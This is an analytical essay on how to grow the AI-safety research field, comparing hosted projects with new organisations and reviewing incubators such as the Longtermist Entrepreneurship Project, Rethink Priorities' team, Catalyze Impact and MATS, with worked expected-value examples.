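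Independence matters most when a project could harm its host's interests. The missing projects that Coefficient Giving would like to see include a highly credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. No AI company could credibly host either, and hosting them would be awkward for an organisation that relies on the companies' cooperation. Kidd told Haimes that some people in the field cannot say publicly what they believe about AI safety because it would look bad. Setting up a separate organisation removes the host's veto, but a funder can still block the project. The commenter who described the pressures on nonprofits argued that only Coefficient Giving could pay for growth on a large scale, so many new organisations might still do what one funder favours.

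Several organisations can also test different approaches and support work that another drops. A critic of MATS complained that it had pushed out the mentors working on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, and that both did important research and had received a lot of support from PIBBSS, another training programme. If MATS had been the only programme, its decision would have mattered much more.

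Kidd argued more broadly that a healthy field has many small start-ups, even if most of them fail. A commenter pointed out that the usual comparison with venture capital is imperfect, because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad safety project can do harm. Kidd replied that most such start-ups would find it hard to do significant damage.

But additional attempts test something new only if they differ. The commenter who warned Kidd against another company that tests AI models argued that people who want to do standard interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) can join Goodfire, and those who want to test models can join METR. On this view, people should found an organisation when no existing one is working on the problem. Kidd would welcome twice as many groups like Apollo and METR, because competition can be good. Both could be right, but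 a second group doing the same work has to show that it would be better or faster than the first group given the same money.

### How MATS grew

MATS is the obvious success story for people who want more new organisations. Its early history supports them less than they might expect.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive says in a letter that the funder first gave MATS a grant in 2019, for $250,000. The funder's grant pages, written under its old name, Open Philanthropy, instead record three grants totalling $195,000, and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* dates that support to November 2021. The later date fits Kidd's account, in which he was choosing mentors for the second programme in 2022. The 2019 date is probably wrong, unless it refers to something before MATS existed.

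The grants went to other organisations that hosted MATS. The main host was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which worked with a similar initiative at Stanford. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy gave the Berkeley initiative about $2.0 million and a second host, AI Safety Support, another $1.5 million.

| Programme | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Host | Participants, as Kidd recalls |
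|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $195,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 |
| Second | $1.0 million | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 30 |
| Third | $3.6 million | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and AI Safety Support | Funding for 60 |

Kidd was one of the five people in the MATS pilot. He gave the organisers suggestions, and they invited him to help run the next programme. He and Christian Smith took over as the organisers, one of whom later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, left. Kidd so learned to lead an organisation inside a project that already had money and hosts. MATS became a separate organisation after it had shown that it worked.

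MATS grew by adding research agendas. Its original mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, and by the fifth programme it had 20 mentors for 63 participants. The early grant pages describe research on AI alignment. A later one from Open Philanthropy adds interpretability and governance, and MATS now lists security as well. Kidd told Haimes that the staff write down agendas they think deserve a boost and choose some mentors to cover them. He compared these choices to a portfolio of long-shot bets.

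An existing organisation can start many lines of research without a new founder for each. This is easier for MATS than for most organisations, because its mentors bring their own research agendas and it has to supply only participants and support. A laboratory that wants another agenda usually has to find someone to lead it and pay them for years.

### Why success stories cannot settle the question

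Kidd describes MATS as one of the few projects to survive from the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful and people launched many field-building programmes. He says it survived mainly because it took personnel and community-health policies seriously and used a committee of experts, the same ones Open Philanthropy would have consulted, to choose mentors. Without a list of the programmes that closed, nobody can tell whether they did the same things.

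The same gap makes it hard to compare new organisations with hosted projects. Suppose 100 teams start organisations and five do very well, while existing organisations take on 20 similar projects and four do very well. Someone who counted only successes would prefer new organisations, even though hosted projects succeeded four times as often. They would probably also miss some of the four hosted successes, since projects inside laboratories are harder to count.

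Even complete lists would not show whether founding a new organisation works better than enlarging an existing one, because founders may differ from people who join existing teams. The most confident and capable people may prefer to found their own organisations, which would then do well because of who leads them. Founders may also be people whose ideas every existing team has turned down, which would make founding look worse than it is. Kidd acknowledges that MATS still finds it hard to tell what would have happened without it, even after years of studying its own results.

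### A test for a particular idea

A funder can avoid the general question by asking three things about the idea on the table.

1. Who could host it? The answer should be a named team with a leader who wants to do the work, since an organisation may agree mainly because money comes with the project. The funder should also consider a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that lends a project its legal status and handles its money. Rethink Priorities offers this to early projects, and several applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round asked Manifund to do it, according to Chen. If paperwork is the only obstacle, a sponsor removes most of it and the team can still run its own project.

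2. What would hosting change? For an interpretability agenda in a laboratory that already does interpretability, probably little. For a scorecard of AI companies, it could change the result. The funder could ask the proposed host whether it would publish a finding that embarrassed its donors or partners, and who would make that decision.

3. How long would each route take? Snodin's team provides one rough comparison. It began looking for projects in April 2023, was running one itself by June, and expected outside founders to start work on another the following January. That is about two months against nine, but the two projects were different and there was only one of each.

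A funder can weigh the last two answers against each other. Suppose the hosted version would start after two months and the independent one after nine, and each would then produce work at a steady rate. Over three years, the hosted project would be active for 34 months and the independent one for 27. Since 27 ÷ 34 is about 0.79, hosting is better unless it reduces the project's monthly value by more than about 21 percent. Over ten years, the figures are 118 and 111 months, and independence is better if hosting reduces monthly value by 6 percent or more. A funder who expects the crucial period to be short should therefore accept a larger loss of monthly value from hosting.

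The calculation assumes that the search for a founder succeeds. If the search had only an even chance of success, the independent route would be worth half as much, and over three years hosting would be better even if it reduced the project's value by 60 percent. Hosts can also back out, so the funder should have the host's agreement and a start date before relying on the quicker route.

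## What attempts to start more projects have achieved

Incubators have had to learn by trying how often a search for a founder succeeds. Their experience also provides a rough test of the competing explanations of what limits new projects, because their staff deal with ideas, founders and funders in turn and can see where projects stall.

### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021. They wanted more people to found organisations that would benefit humanity's long-term future, such as ones working on AI risk, biosecurity or society's resilience to disasters. Open Philanthropy gave the project $680,000 in two grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund offered another $200,000 for the founders it supported. The project spent about $300,000 on some grants and roughly two staff-years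 of work. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money went unused, so a lack of money does not explain the results.

In June 2020 the team surveyed people who saw themselves as current or possible founders. More than 250 replied. Most showed some entrepreneurial inclination, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermist work. The team had promoted the survey only moderately and suspected it had missed many people.

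In the survey, people said they lacked access to funding or time to work on their ideas. Early the next year the team interviewed 40 potential founders, mostly survey respondents and people those respondents had recommended. Most said money was not holding them back, though some did not know how to reach funders without connections. The team concluded that people most often lacked a clear structure to work in and good advisers. Much the same group produced three different diagnoses, depending on who was asking and how, so people's own accounts of what holds them back are evidently not a reliable way to identify a bottleneck.

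In autumn 2020 the team paid ten people to spend ten weeks looking for something to found. The fellows had no fixed ideas at the start, worked about 16 hours a week, and received weekly coaching and introductions to advisers. One dropped out, and the other nine formed seven groups, five of which had only one member. Each group could ask a four-person panel, which included Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, for up to $100,000. Two groups did not apply, and the panel rejected another two. It made offers to the remaining three:

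- Josh Jacobson could have $53,000 for six months to research physical measures that protect people or help them work better, such as cleaner air and preparations for nuclear war or earthquakes.
- One team could have $30,000 for three months to explore ways of building the effective altruism movement, including outreach around books.
- One person could have $16,000 towards a change of career, instead of money for the venture they had pitched.

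Of the three recipients, only Jacobson went ahead. The team preferred work that would do more for its members' careers, and the third recipient found a job. One of the organisers later explained in an online discussion that the panel had more than $300,000 available but kept two of the offers small because it was unsure what the recipients would do. One of these offers was still more than the recipients had asked for.

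Three of the five applications led to offers, a far higher success rate than in open grant rounds, though these five applicants had already been selected and coached for months. The panel's decisions suggest that funders trusted the fellows less than the organisers did, but not that money or assessors' time was short. Funders wanted short grants and frequent check-ins, and the organisers came to think that their own enthusiasm had kept them from questioning the limits of the fellows' expertise. The fellowship cost about $80,000 and took 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time.

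### Matching ideas with founders

In spring 2021 the team tried starting from ideas. It picked 15 from existing lists, most of them described in between one sentence and a few paragraphs. For each idea it looked for a "patron", a respected person who would advise the founder, and then approached people who might lead the project.

The people the team approached were surprisingly willing to take on somebody else's idea. Of the 50 contacted, 90 percent replied, 24 percent applied to be the founder and 22 percent offered to advise. The team found some promising candidates for every idea, including those that needed specialised experience. But only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where a patron assessed the candidates.

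Most of the other ideas failed earlier, when someone looked at them closely. Four in five potential patrons were interested at first, but 44 percent decided the timing was wrong and 22 percent lost enthusiasm as they discussed the details. Some ideas needed a research project before anyone could found an organisation, and others seemed several years too early. The team also dropped some because it did not know how long it would exist, so it could not promise founders as much support as they would need.

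This trial is the best experimental evidence that unscoped ideas hold projects back, but its organisers concluded that talent was also likely to be a significant bottleneck. Both can be true, because someone can look promising enough to approach and still fail a serious assessment. Only one idea reached that stage, so the trial could not show how many of the 12 or so applicants would have passed.

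The team also tried advising existing organisations. In summer 2020, Leung worked with three young longtermist organisations on strategy, hiring and finding mentors. They rated the help very useful, but she stopped because she thought it mostly brought forward discussions they would have had anyway. She knew of few other organisations that were both very promising and unable to find decent support.

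The project closed mainly because it ran out of people to lead it, a shortage of the kind it had set out to study. It still had money and several ideas for what to try next. One of its three founders left for a job that looked more valuable, another went to graduate school, and the third did not want to carry on alone. The founders attribute this mostly to personal circumstances, but add that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising.

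### Was it entrepreneurial enough?

An1lam objected that the programme had come to look much like ordinary effective altruist activity, with a lot of research and strategic thinking and too little of the start-up habit of releasing something early and improving it. An1lam also thought that requiring experience in both longtermism and entrepreneurship was too restrictive. If plenty of people had both, an incubator would be less necessary, and most founders of successful organisations such as GiveWell and the Future of Humanity Institute hadn't done anything similar before. An1lam suggested that funders should ask whether their projects do good on balance as a group, instead of avoiding every project that might do harm.

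Leung replied that an ecosystem of new organisations does not need to begin with experienced founders. The team had found only that few people were ready to start something substantial immediately, so she favoured building a community of founders or bringing people in-house to develop projects. She would support a risky project if its expected value was high and its founder had taken sensible precautions. The fellowship had drawn on start-up methods, and some of its advisers were experienced entrepreneurs.

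They disagreed more sharply about Y Combinator, the best-known programme for commercial start-ups. An1lam pointed out that its pool of founders had also been small when it began. Leung answered that few longtermist ideas fit its model, in which founders look for a product that people want and then expand. Another participant gave the example of Dropbox, whose founders could become the experts by doing the work because nobody was yet an expert in storing files online. In AI safety and biosecurity, experts already exist, and learning by trial and error can do harm.

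An1lam is right that the survey's figure of fewer than 25 doesn't measure how many people could acquire the experience they lack. The fellowship accepted less experienced people, and one group in seven started a funded project. But it took only 16 hours a week for ten weeks, or about four weeks of full-time work, so it was a weak test of what such people could do with a year's salary and a partner whose skills complement theirs.

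### Rethink Priorities' search for AI projects

Two years later, Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team tried again, with three planned experiments (Rethink Priorities, 2023). It would develop ideas and look for people to lead them; look for exceptional people and find ideas that suited them; and hire one or two founders for 3 to 12 months while they worked out what to start. The team aimed for five detailed plans by the end of June 2023 and one new project by the end of October.

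In practice, the team tested little more than searching for people to lead its own ideas. Snodin, who led the team, lists approaches it did not try, including a concerted search for founders with projects tailored to them and a founders-in-residence programme. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether a small team can choose an idea first and then recruit someone to lead it.

According to *Existential Security Incubation*, a team at Rethink Priorities collected about 300 ideas, scored them on potential impact, cost, risk of harm, neglectedness and ease of piloting, and investigated those that ranked highest. The team seriously considered 19 ideas and searched for founders for 4 of them. It expected to launch one outside project in January 2024, about two months behind schedule. The team also ran an AI advocacy project itself.

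Snodin came to doubt the scoring. Staff scored projects they did not understand very well, and as far as he remembered, the results did not differ much from their first impressions. He thought it would have been better to learn in depth how the people most involved in AI risk saw each project. At least once, the team thought it had found a gap after investigating fairly thoroughly, then discovered that other organisations were already working there. Ideas also needed much more work than expected before the team was confident enough to recommend them.

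All this took about 2.5 staff-years between April and December 2023, plus another 0.4 on the advocacy project. From these figures Snodin very roughly estimates that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch about two projects a year. The arithmetic appears to count only the outside launch:

1 launch ÷ 2.5 staff-years × 5 staff = 2 launches a year

One launch is very little to estimate a rate from. If the two founders had backed out in December, the estimate would have been zero, and a second outside launch would have doubled it to four a year. If launches occur independently and at a steady average rate, a standard 95 percent interval around one observed launch runs from about 0.05 to 11 launches a year for a team of five. The estimate shows that launches took a lot of staff time in this case, but it is almost useless as a forecast for another incubator.

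### Why the team stopped

Snodin gives three main reasons for moving away from incubation. Funding was harder to get than expected, AI projects were difficult for generalists to incubate, and the pool of founders seemed weaker than the team had hoped.

Funders had higher standards than Snodin had realised, took a long time to answer and were sceptical of incubation in particular. Some were unsure whether the field needed more projects or should improve existing ones. Others doubted that this team, whose members had one to five years' experience working on existential risk, would be especially good at finding strong founders. The team could not easily raise money to pay founders in residence or to hire people who had run incubators. Snodin also came to see new projects as less valuable because funding was tight.

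The team's decision in June 2023 to work only on AI made recruitment harder. The team chose AI because most of its best ideas were about AI and growing public concern seemed to make such work more tractable. Snodin still thinks this was right, but it ruled out many people with business experience who knew little about AI risk, a group the team had originally hoped to attract. The team also knew less about AI than about some other areas, such as preparing society to survive a catastrophe.

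Snodin's doubts about the founder pool rest on a single full search, in which the team looked for someone to run a university programme preparing students for careers in US AI policy. The advertisement from Rethink Priorities (2023) offered $4,500 to $6,500 a month during the pilot, or $54,000 to $78,000 a year for full-time work, and no visa sponsorship. It promised seed funding for the pilot, but the founders would then have to raise their own money. Few candidates knew much about US policy careers. Snodin acknowledges that the lack of financial security may have put off the most experienced people, so the search mainly shows how few suitable founders were available on those terms.

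The obstacles reinforced one another. Funders doubted that the team could find strong founders, so the team could not offer founders much security, which made strong founders harder to find. Better funding might have produced a different list of candidates, so the final search alone is not enough to show that a shortage of founders was to blame.

### What became of the projects

Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who had not worked together before, founded the university project. Joseph had started a student charity that raised $300,000 over three years, and Saxena was a lawyer who had worked in climate and nuclear law and at a legal software start-up. Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US* records a $25,000 grant for their pilot, and Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to continue their pay and support for up to four months.

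The $25,000 came from Renan Araujo, who had been on the team that developed the idea and was going to help oversee the project. He disclosed this and explained that other grantmakers could not decide before the planned start in January. The grant is therefore weak evidence of whether an independent funder would have backed the project. It also shows that slow grant assessment can delay a project even after a team has found an idea and founders.

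Araujo thought the project might run short of money, choose an ineffective pilot or suffer from problems between its founders. The Manifund entry lists the grant as active and doesn't report what the pilot achieved, so it is unclear whether the pilot succeeded. It is also unclear whether the research Jacobson began after the earlier fellowship succeeded. Snodin believes the internal advocacy project did some good, but he does not name it or give results that outsiders could check.

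Another way to start projects may be for one person to build a project and then hand it over, as happened with Condor Camp, a programme in Brazil that looks for people who could work on existential risk. According to Rethink Priorities, Araujo began it as a research project at the organisation, ran a pilot and experimented for a year before Carmen Medina replaced him as director. Because the programme already existed, she could judge it by more than a written plan. This approach requires someone willing to give up a project they built, but the idea can be tested without first finding a founder.

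Rethink Priorities also continued to support organisations that already had leaders. Its *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* reports that it sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, with expected spending of $6.45 million, and gives Apollo Research and Epoch as examples. When a reader asked why it no longer listed any staff under existential security, Rethink Priorities staff replied that work on the subject continued in another research team and in the projects they support. Supporting seven projects is not the same as starting seven new ones, but the figure suggests that more existing teams wanted administrative help than there were founders looking for an idea.

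### Catalyze Impact

Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, came closer to what An1lam had wanted because it was willing to combine people who each had only part of the necessary experience. Its call for applicants, *AI Safety Incubation Program*, invited people with technical experience and generalists who had run operations or founded organisations. The generalists needed to know roughly as much about AI safety as an introductory BlueDot course teaches. The programme would help them find partners.

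Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, a 2023 funding proposal, describes a three-month pilot for up to 20 people, partly online and partly in London. Catalyze wanted $635,000 and thought it could run a smaller version with at least $260,000. By mid-2024 it had raised about $130,000 and received about 130 expressions of interest. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 instead of in the first half of 2024 as planned, evidently because of a lack of money or funders' doubts about the programme.

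Ryan Kidd, who recommended a $15,000 grant to Catalyze and advised it unpaid, shared some of those doubts. He noted that two of the three organisers had little experience building organisations, and that there might not be enough senior research talent for many viable new ones. He recommended a small trial before a large programme.

Unusually, Catalyze had published targets in advance, which makes its results easier to judge.

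| Target from 2023 | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 30% of the organisations raise over $1 million within a year | By March 2026 most of about 15 organisations, including later ones, had raised six or seven figures; Catalyze does not say how many passed $1 million |
| At least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years | The two years end in early 2027 |
| Three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the programme after four months | At least 7 of the 11 organisations introduced after the pilot had a single founder |

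The March 2026 figures come from Catalyze's own website, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. "Six or seven figures" could mean $100,000 or several million, so it is unclear whether the funding target was reached. The result on co-founders looks weaker, although the comparison is inexact because Catalyze's introduction of the eleven organisations covers organisations, while the target is for participants. Some matches may also have taken longer to form. The introduction lists Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau each as the sole founder of a company or nonprofit that uses AI to automate safety research, and they later founded Coordinal Research together. A merger like theirs reduces the number of organisations but may well improve the work.

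New organisations initially raised much less than they wanted. In an update after the pilot, Catalyze Impact picked out three promising ones and reported what they had received through its network of donors:

| Organisation | Wanted | Received through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Luthien, which develops AI control for practical use | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Wiser Human, which tests safeguards against AI systems that try to evade them | $400,000 | $15,000 |
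| Coordinal Research | $500,000 (its founders' two earlier requests together) | $110,000 |

Altogether, the founders had received less than a quarter of the money they wanted. They may have raised more elsewhere, and what a founder requests isn't necessarily what a project needs. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network* was also open to fairly small donors, who could join if they were able to give at least $15,000 a year or invest at least $20,000. Still, money remained an obstacle for these founders after they had got through selection, training and launch. This fits the earlier evidence that money for small grants can run short while large funders have plenty.

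Catalyze's effect on the number of starts is hard to judge, because some of the eleven organisations existed before the programme. Jonathan Happel, for example, had been working full-time on TamperSec, which makes tamper-resistant enclosures for AI hardware, since September 2024 and had support from several other sources. Participants estimated that the programme had brought their work forward by about 11 months on average. If that is right and the important work has to happen within five years, the programme added 11 months of work to the 49 that would have happened anyway. But Mehta could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze, and an average can hide a few cases like his. Participants may also have overstated the programme's effect, since they had just received help and may have wanted more.

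By March 2026 Catalyze had moved to individual support and offered founders a stipend so they could work full-time. Leung had given up one-to-one advice partly because it did not scale. One-to-one support may make more sense at Catalyze, because it works with people who have not yet established an organisation. Leung's three organisations could have found help elsewhere.

### Charity Entrepreneurship as a comparison

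Outside existential risk, the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship has produced far more organisations, mostly in global health and animal welfare. In a 2025 recruitment post, it says that since 2018 it has given out $3.6 million in seed grants and helped found more than 50 charities, which have raised over $68 million. That averages about $72,000 in seed grants and $1.4 million in total funds raised per charity, although a few large charities may account for most of the total. These figures are the programme's own, and they don't show how many of the charities have closed or how well the typical one works.

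Charity Entrepreneurship does most of the work on ideas before founders arrive. Its researchers recommended six ideas for the February 2026 intake. For September 2026, Ambitious Impact, which runs the programme, accepted would-be founders of global health organisations only if they did not already have their own idea. Charity Entrepreneurship's record suggests that founders do not always do badly with other people's ideas, a risk that some funders raised with Snodin.

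Charity Entrepreneurship has more favourable conditions than Catalyze in several ways, starting with the number of candidates. It had over 1,000 applicants when Alexandra Bos applied, before she started Catalyze, while Catalyze had about 130 expressions of interest for its pilot. With about eight times as many people to choose from, an incubator can reject far more of them and still fill its places.

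Health charities can also build on earlier evidence. If a vaccination programme worked in one region, researchers can estimate what it would cost elsewhere and give founders a fairly complete plan. The founders can count the children who receive vaccines and change course within months, whereas founders of AI-risk projects have no comparable count. Evaluators such as GiveWell can then help donors decide which health charities deserve to grow.

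The need for specialised knowledge and the risk of harm also limited whom Snodin's team could recruit. Charity Entrepreneurship therefore shows that an incubator can supply ideas, match founders and launch organisations regularly when ideas are easy to check and many people can carry them out, but not how much of this an incubator could do in a field where neither is true. The organisers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project thought community-building projects, such as training programmes, had the best prospects. These need less expertise in AI or biology.

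### Where each attempt lost its candidates

The incubators counted different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. The table gives the stage at which each attempt lost the largest share.

| Attempt | From start to finish | Largest loss | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship survey | Over 250 respondents; fewer than 25 with strong records in both fields | Experience | Few people had done both kinds of work |
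| Longtermist Entrepreneurship fellowship | 7 groups; 5 applications; 3 offers; 1 start | Taking up an offer | Recipients preferred other work; the grants were small and short |
| Longtermist Entrepreneurship matching | 15 ideas; 1 with candidates under assessment | Working out the idea | Patrons lost interest, ideas needed work, the team could not promise support |
| Existential Security Team | About 300 ideas; 19 serious candidates; 4 founder searches; 1 outside launch | First screening of ideas | The team could investigate only a few |
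| Catalyze Impact pilot | About 130 expressions of interest; 11 organisations | Before or during selection | The programme had limited places; some people may not have applied |

The stage where the most ideas or people drop out isn't necessarily the bottleneck. The Existential Security Team dropped 94 percent of its ideas in the first screening, but four people cannot investigate 300 projects, so it would have had to drop most of them even if all had been excellent. Similarly, Catalyze's original plan had room for only 20 of the 130 interested people, no matter how good they were.

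Losses that the staff were trying to prevent are more informative. The matching trial's staff wanted all 15 ideas to move forward, and most of the failures came from the state of the ideas and the lack of continuing support. The fellowship's staff wanted people to accept their grants, but two of the three offers failed because the recipients preferred something else. Of the four Existential Security Team ideas that reached a founder search, three did not lead to an outside launch. But the team ran a full search for only one of the four, so this does not show that searches for founders fail 75 percent of the time.

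Lack of money held back only some of these trials. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project left much of its money unspent in 2021, while the Existential Security Team struggled to raise any more in 2023, and Catalyze had to postpone its pilot. The trials therefore give some support to each of the rival diagnoses. They fit better with the view that ideas, willing founders and funders' confidence all limit how many projects start, and affect one another, than with the view that there is a single binding constraint.

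### What such small trials can establish

None of these programmes had a control group to show what participants would have done without it. An incubator with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and follow everyone for several years. If the programme raised the share of applicants who founded an organisation from 25 to 40 percent, the trial would need about 150 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Catalyze received only about 130 expressions of interest in total. In a field this small, several incubators would have to pool their results, or researchers would have to rely on close study of individual cases.

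The published accounts are also skewed in both directions. Programmes that are still running need donors and publish testimonials, while the two fullest accounts of what went wrong come from teams that had stopped.

The teams' inexperience is another reason not to generalise from the failures. Leung and her colleagues were unsure afterwards whether they had the right background, and Snodin advised people who want to run an incubator to found something themselves first. Both described the ideal team as having experience starting organisations, deep knowledge of the field and good access to funders, and neither team had all three. Coefficient Giving comes much closer to this, but it cannot serve as a comparison without figures for its founder searches.

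Even a reliable count of launches would not measure how much good the new projects do. The Existential Security Team met its target of one launch, slightly late, but nobody could yet know the project's value. Catalyze's target of conference papers is closer to a measure of research, but a paper can pass peer review without affecting how anyone builds or governs AI. It would be more useful to follow each project for several years and record who used its work, what they did differently because of it, and whether the founders gave up something equally valuable to start it.

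## Whether an additional project raises total impact

A launch does not prove that the field is better off, because a new project uses people, money and assessors' time that could have gone to other work. The net effect of one more start is

net effect = expected value + what others learn − displacement − expected harm

A project's expected value is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probability. Displacement is the loss of what its people, money and assessors would otherwise have produced. Learning has its own term because other teams can use a project's findings and learn from its mistakes even if the project achieves nothing.

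In an invented example, ten new projects each have a 10 percent chance of producing 100 units of impact and otherwise produce 2. The staff of each project would have produced 8 units elsewhere. Leaving learning and harm aside, the net effect is

10 × (0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 2) − 10 × 8 = 118 − 80 = 38

If the chance of success is only 5 percent, the gain becomes a loss:

10 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2) − 10 × 8 = 69 − 80 = −11

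The projects break even at about a 6 percent chance of success. Few assessors could tell a 5 percent chance from a 7 percent one, so they often won't know whether a proposal is above or below break-even. At 5 percent, the projects would still be worth starting if other teams learned something worth more than 1.1 units from each. Other teams are more likely to learn that much from ten projects that fail in different ways than from ten that fail in the same way.

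### When many attempts pay

In the example, a success produces 92 units more than the staff would have produced elsewhere, and a failure produces 6 fewer, so one success offsets about 15 failures. This is the usual argument for starting many projects when nobody can predict which ones will succeed. In the example, the argument works if there are nine failures for every success, but not if there are 19.

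A good policy can look bad for a while. If each of the ten projects has a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 35 percent chance that none succeeds, in which case they produce 20 units instead of 80. A funder that judges the policy by one small batch could easily abandon it too soon.

A field can also expand for too long. Suppose it starts the ten projects with a 10 percent chance and then adds ten with a 5 percent chance. The average chance is 7.5 percent, which is above the break-even point, and the twenty projects together gain 27, but the first ten alone would have gained 38. A good overall record is therefore not enough to justify expansion, because the added projects may be reducing the total gain.

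Stopping failures early would make the added projects more valuable. Suppose it becomes clear after a quarter of the time which projects will fail, and their staff return to their other work. Failures then take a quarter as much time from that work and produce a quarter as much. With a 5 percent chance of success, the ten projects would gain about 32 units instead of losing 11. Venture capitalists rely heavily on early stopping. It is harder in existential-risk research, where feedback is weak and staff may not be able to return to the jobs they left.

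Venture capital also offers evidence on what happens when investors fund more companies. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27 percent had gone bankrupt. They asked whether investors choose worse companies in booms, when they fund many at once, or riskier ones. Both would lead to more bankruptcies, but only riskier companies should also have bigger successes.

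Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in a boom were more likely to go bankrupt. But among the companies that went public, those first funded in a boom were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and more citations to those patents. This pattern was especially strong among the most experienced investors, so an influx of inexperienced investors does not fully explain it.

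A boom might coincide with exciting new technology. To separate the effect of money from that of better opportunities, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount raised five to eight quarters earlier by leveraged buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and other large investors often invest in buyouts and venture capital together, so some money reaches venture capital for reasons that have little to do with new inventions. The result held up, which suggests that plentiful money itself makes investors more willing to experiment.

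For existential-risk research, the study is most useful for interpreting failures. If more projects fail after a funding increase, that alone does not show that funders have lowered their standards, and one also has to look at the best projects. The study gives weaker support for starting more projects, because the average result can rise or fall when the spread widens. The field also has no good equivalent of share prices or patents.

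### Whether quality falls as applicants multiply

How likely an added project is to succeed depends on who founds and staffs it. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argues for growing the field quickly and admits that he doesn't really understand the worry that this would dilute its quality. He writes that if outreach attracts many weak candidates, grantmakers and selective training programmes can keep their standards high, and funders can slow growth as a last resort.

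Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He argued that some people stay after the field turns them away. Many think they deserve its money and jobs, so they learn to look like the people it wants, which makes every way of judging talent less reliable. In the worst case, he argued, organised groups try to weaken the field's judgement to get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

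Kidd answered that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. He added that its acceptance rate had fallen from 33 percent to 4.3 percent in three years. Habryka replied that his theory predicts a falling rate, because more applicants mean more people trying to game the selection. Kidd agreed that the figures were not evidence against the theory by themselves and said he had wanted to give the full picture.

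Habryka's point about the acceptance rate holds even if nobody games the selection test. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, the test passes 90 percent of strong applicants and 5 percent of weaker ones. When more people pass than there are places, the programme chooses among them at random. In the last row, weaker applicants have learned what the test rewards, so 10 percent of them pass.

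| | Applicants | Strong applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Strong people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 30 | 31 | 31% | 27 |
| Later year | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5% | 49 |
| Later year, with gaming | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 5% | 32 |

The acceptance rate falls sharply while the share of strong participants drops from almost nine in ten to about half. With gaming, the share drops to a third but the acceptance rate stays at 5 percent, so the decline can't be seen from the acceptance rate. The number of strong participants still rises in both later years. Similarly, Kidd thinks the share of MATS participants with a strong talent for opening new lines of research has fallen, but that their number has generally risen as the programme has grown.

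Whether the bigger programme is better then depends on the drawbacks of admitting weaker participants, who take up mentors' time and sometimes go on to ask for grants. A commenter on Kidd's post added that screening takes up highly skilled people's time and leads assessors to overlook good candidates in the crowd. The commenter also thought people need able peers to develop, so many weaker newcomers joining local groups would hurt future applicants before they applied to any selective programme. If a few people do most of the valuable research, those people may care more about the density of talent in a field than about its size.

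Another commenter who works in field-building noted that investment banks, consultancies and trading firms attract many applicants who try to game their criteria, yet still seem to do fine. A trading firm can eventually see who loses money, but the commenter conceded that AI safety has worse feedback, which makes it harder to notice someone who is only trying to look good.

Any decline in quality might also have come from using up an initial backlog of people. One commenter guessed that the first MATS programmes drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and were waiting for something like it. If so, quality would have fallen once and need not keep falling as the field grows.

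The dispute is partly about what quality means. Habryka suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because more of the mentors were looking for machine learning skill. Kidd mostly agreed, and thought this was good because most mentors want people who can carry out research. Habryka told Kidd that additional machine learning skill matters little to him, and he cares more about whether participants understand the wider problem and are worried about it.

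Several kinds of data would still narrow the disagreement. MATS could mix old and new applications, remove names and dates, and have the same assessors score them all. Habryka asked for ratings broken down by mentor, which would show whether people who have mentored in many programmes see a change. A participant in two programmes suggested a short test, without internet access, on basic questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power. Giving every group the same test would record the kind of understanding Habryka thinks is disappearing.

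Later results matter more than scores at entry. Kidd proposed following the participants of several training programmes over time. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests comparing fellows who barely got in with applicants who barely missed. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference would mostly reflect the programme. If the fellows achieve little more than the other group, the last places were not worth much. Few people in each round are that close to the cutoff, so the comparison would need several rounds. It should also count outstanding results separately, since an average could hide one fellow whose work justified the cost of everyone else's place.

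### What the people and money would otherwise have done

Displacement can matter as much as the chance of success. If the staff in the opening example would have produced only 2 units elsewhere, the ten projects with a 5 percent chance would gain 49 units instead of losing 11. The case for more starts therefore depends heavily on one of its five assumptions, that new organisations hire people who could not otherwise contribute.

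An employer's loss when someone leaves also depends on the replacement. If a researcher who produces 8 units a year is replaced by someone from outside the field who produces 6, the field loses only 2 units a year. If nobody suitable is available, it loses all 8. The shortage of senior people that makes founders hard to find therefore also increases what the field loses when one of them leaves a job to start a project. A project hosted by an existing organisation may displace less other work, because it can share managers and offices.

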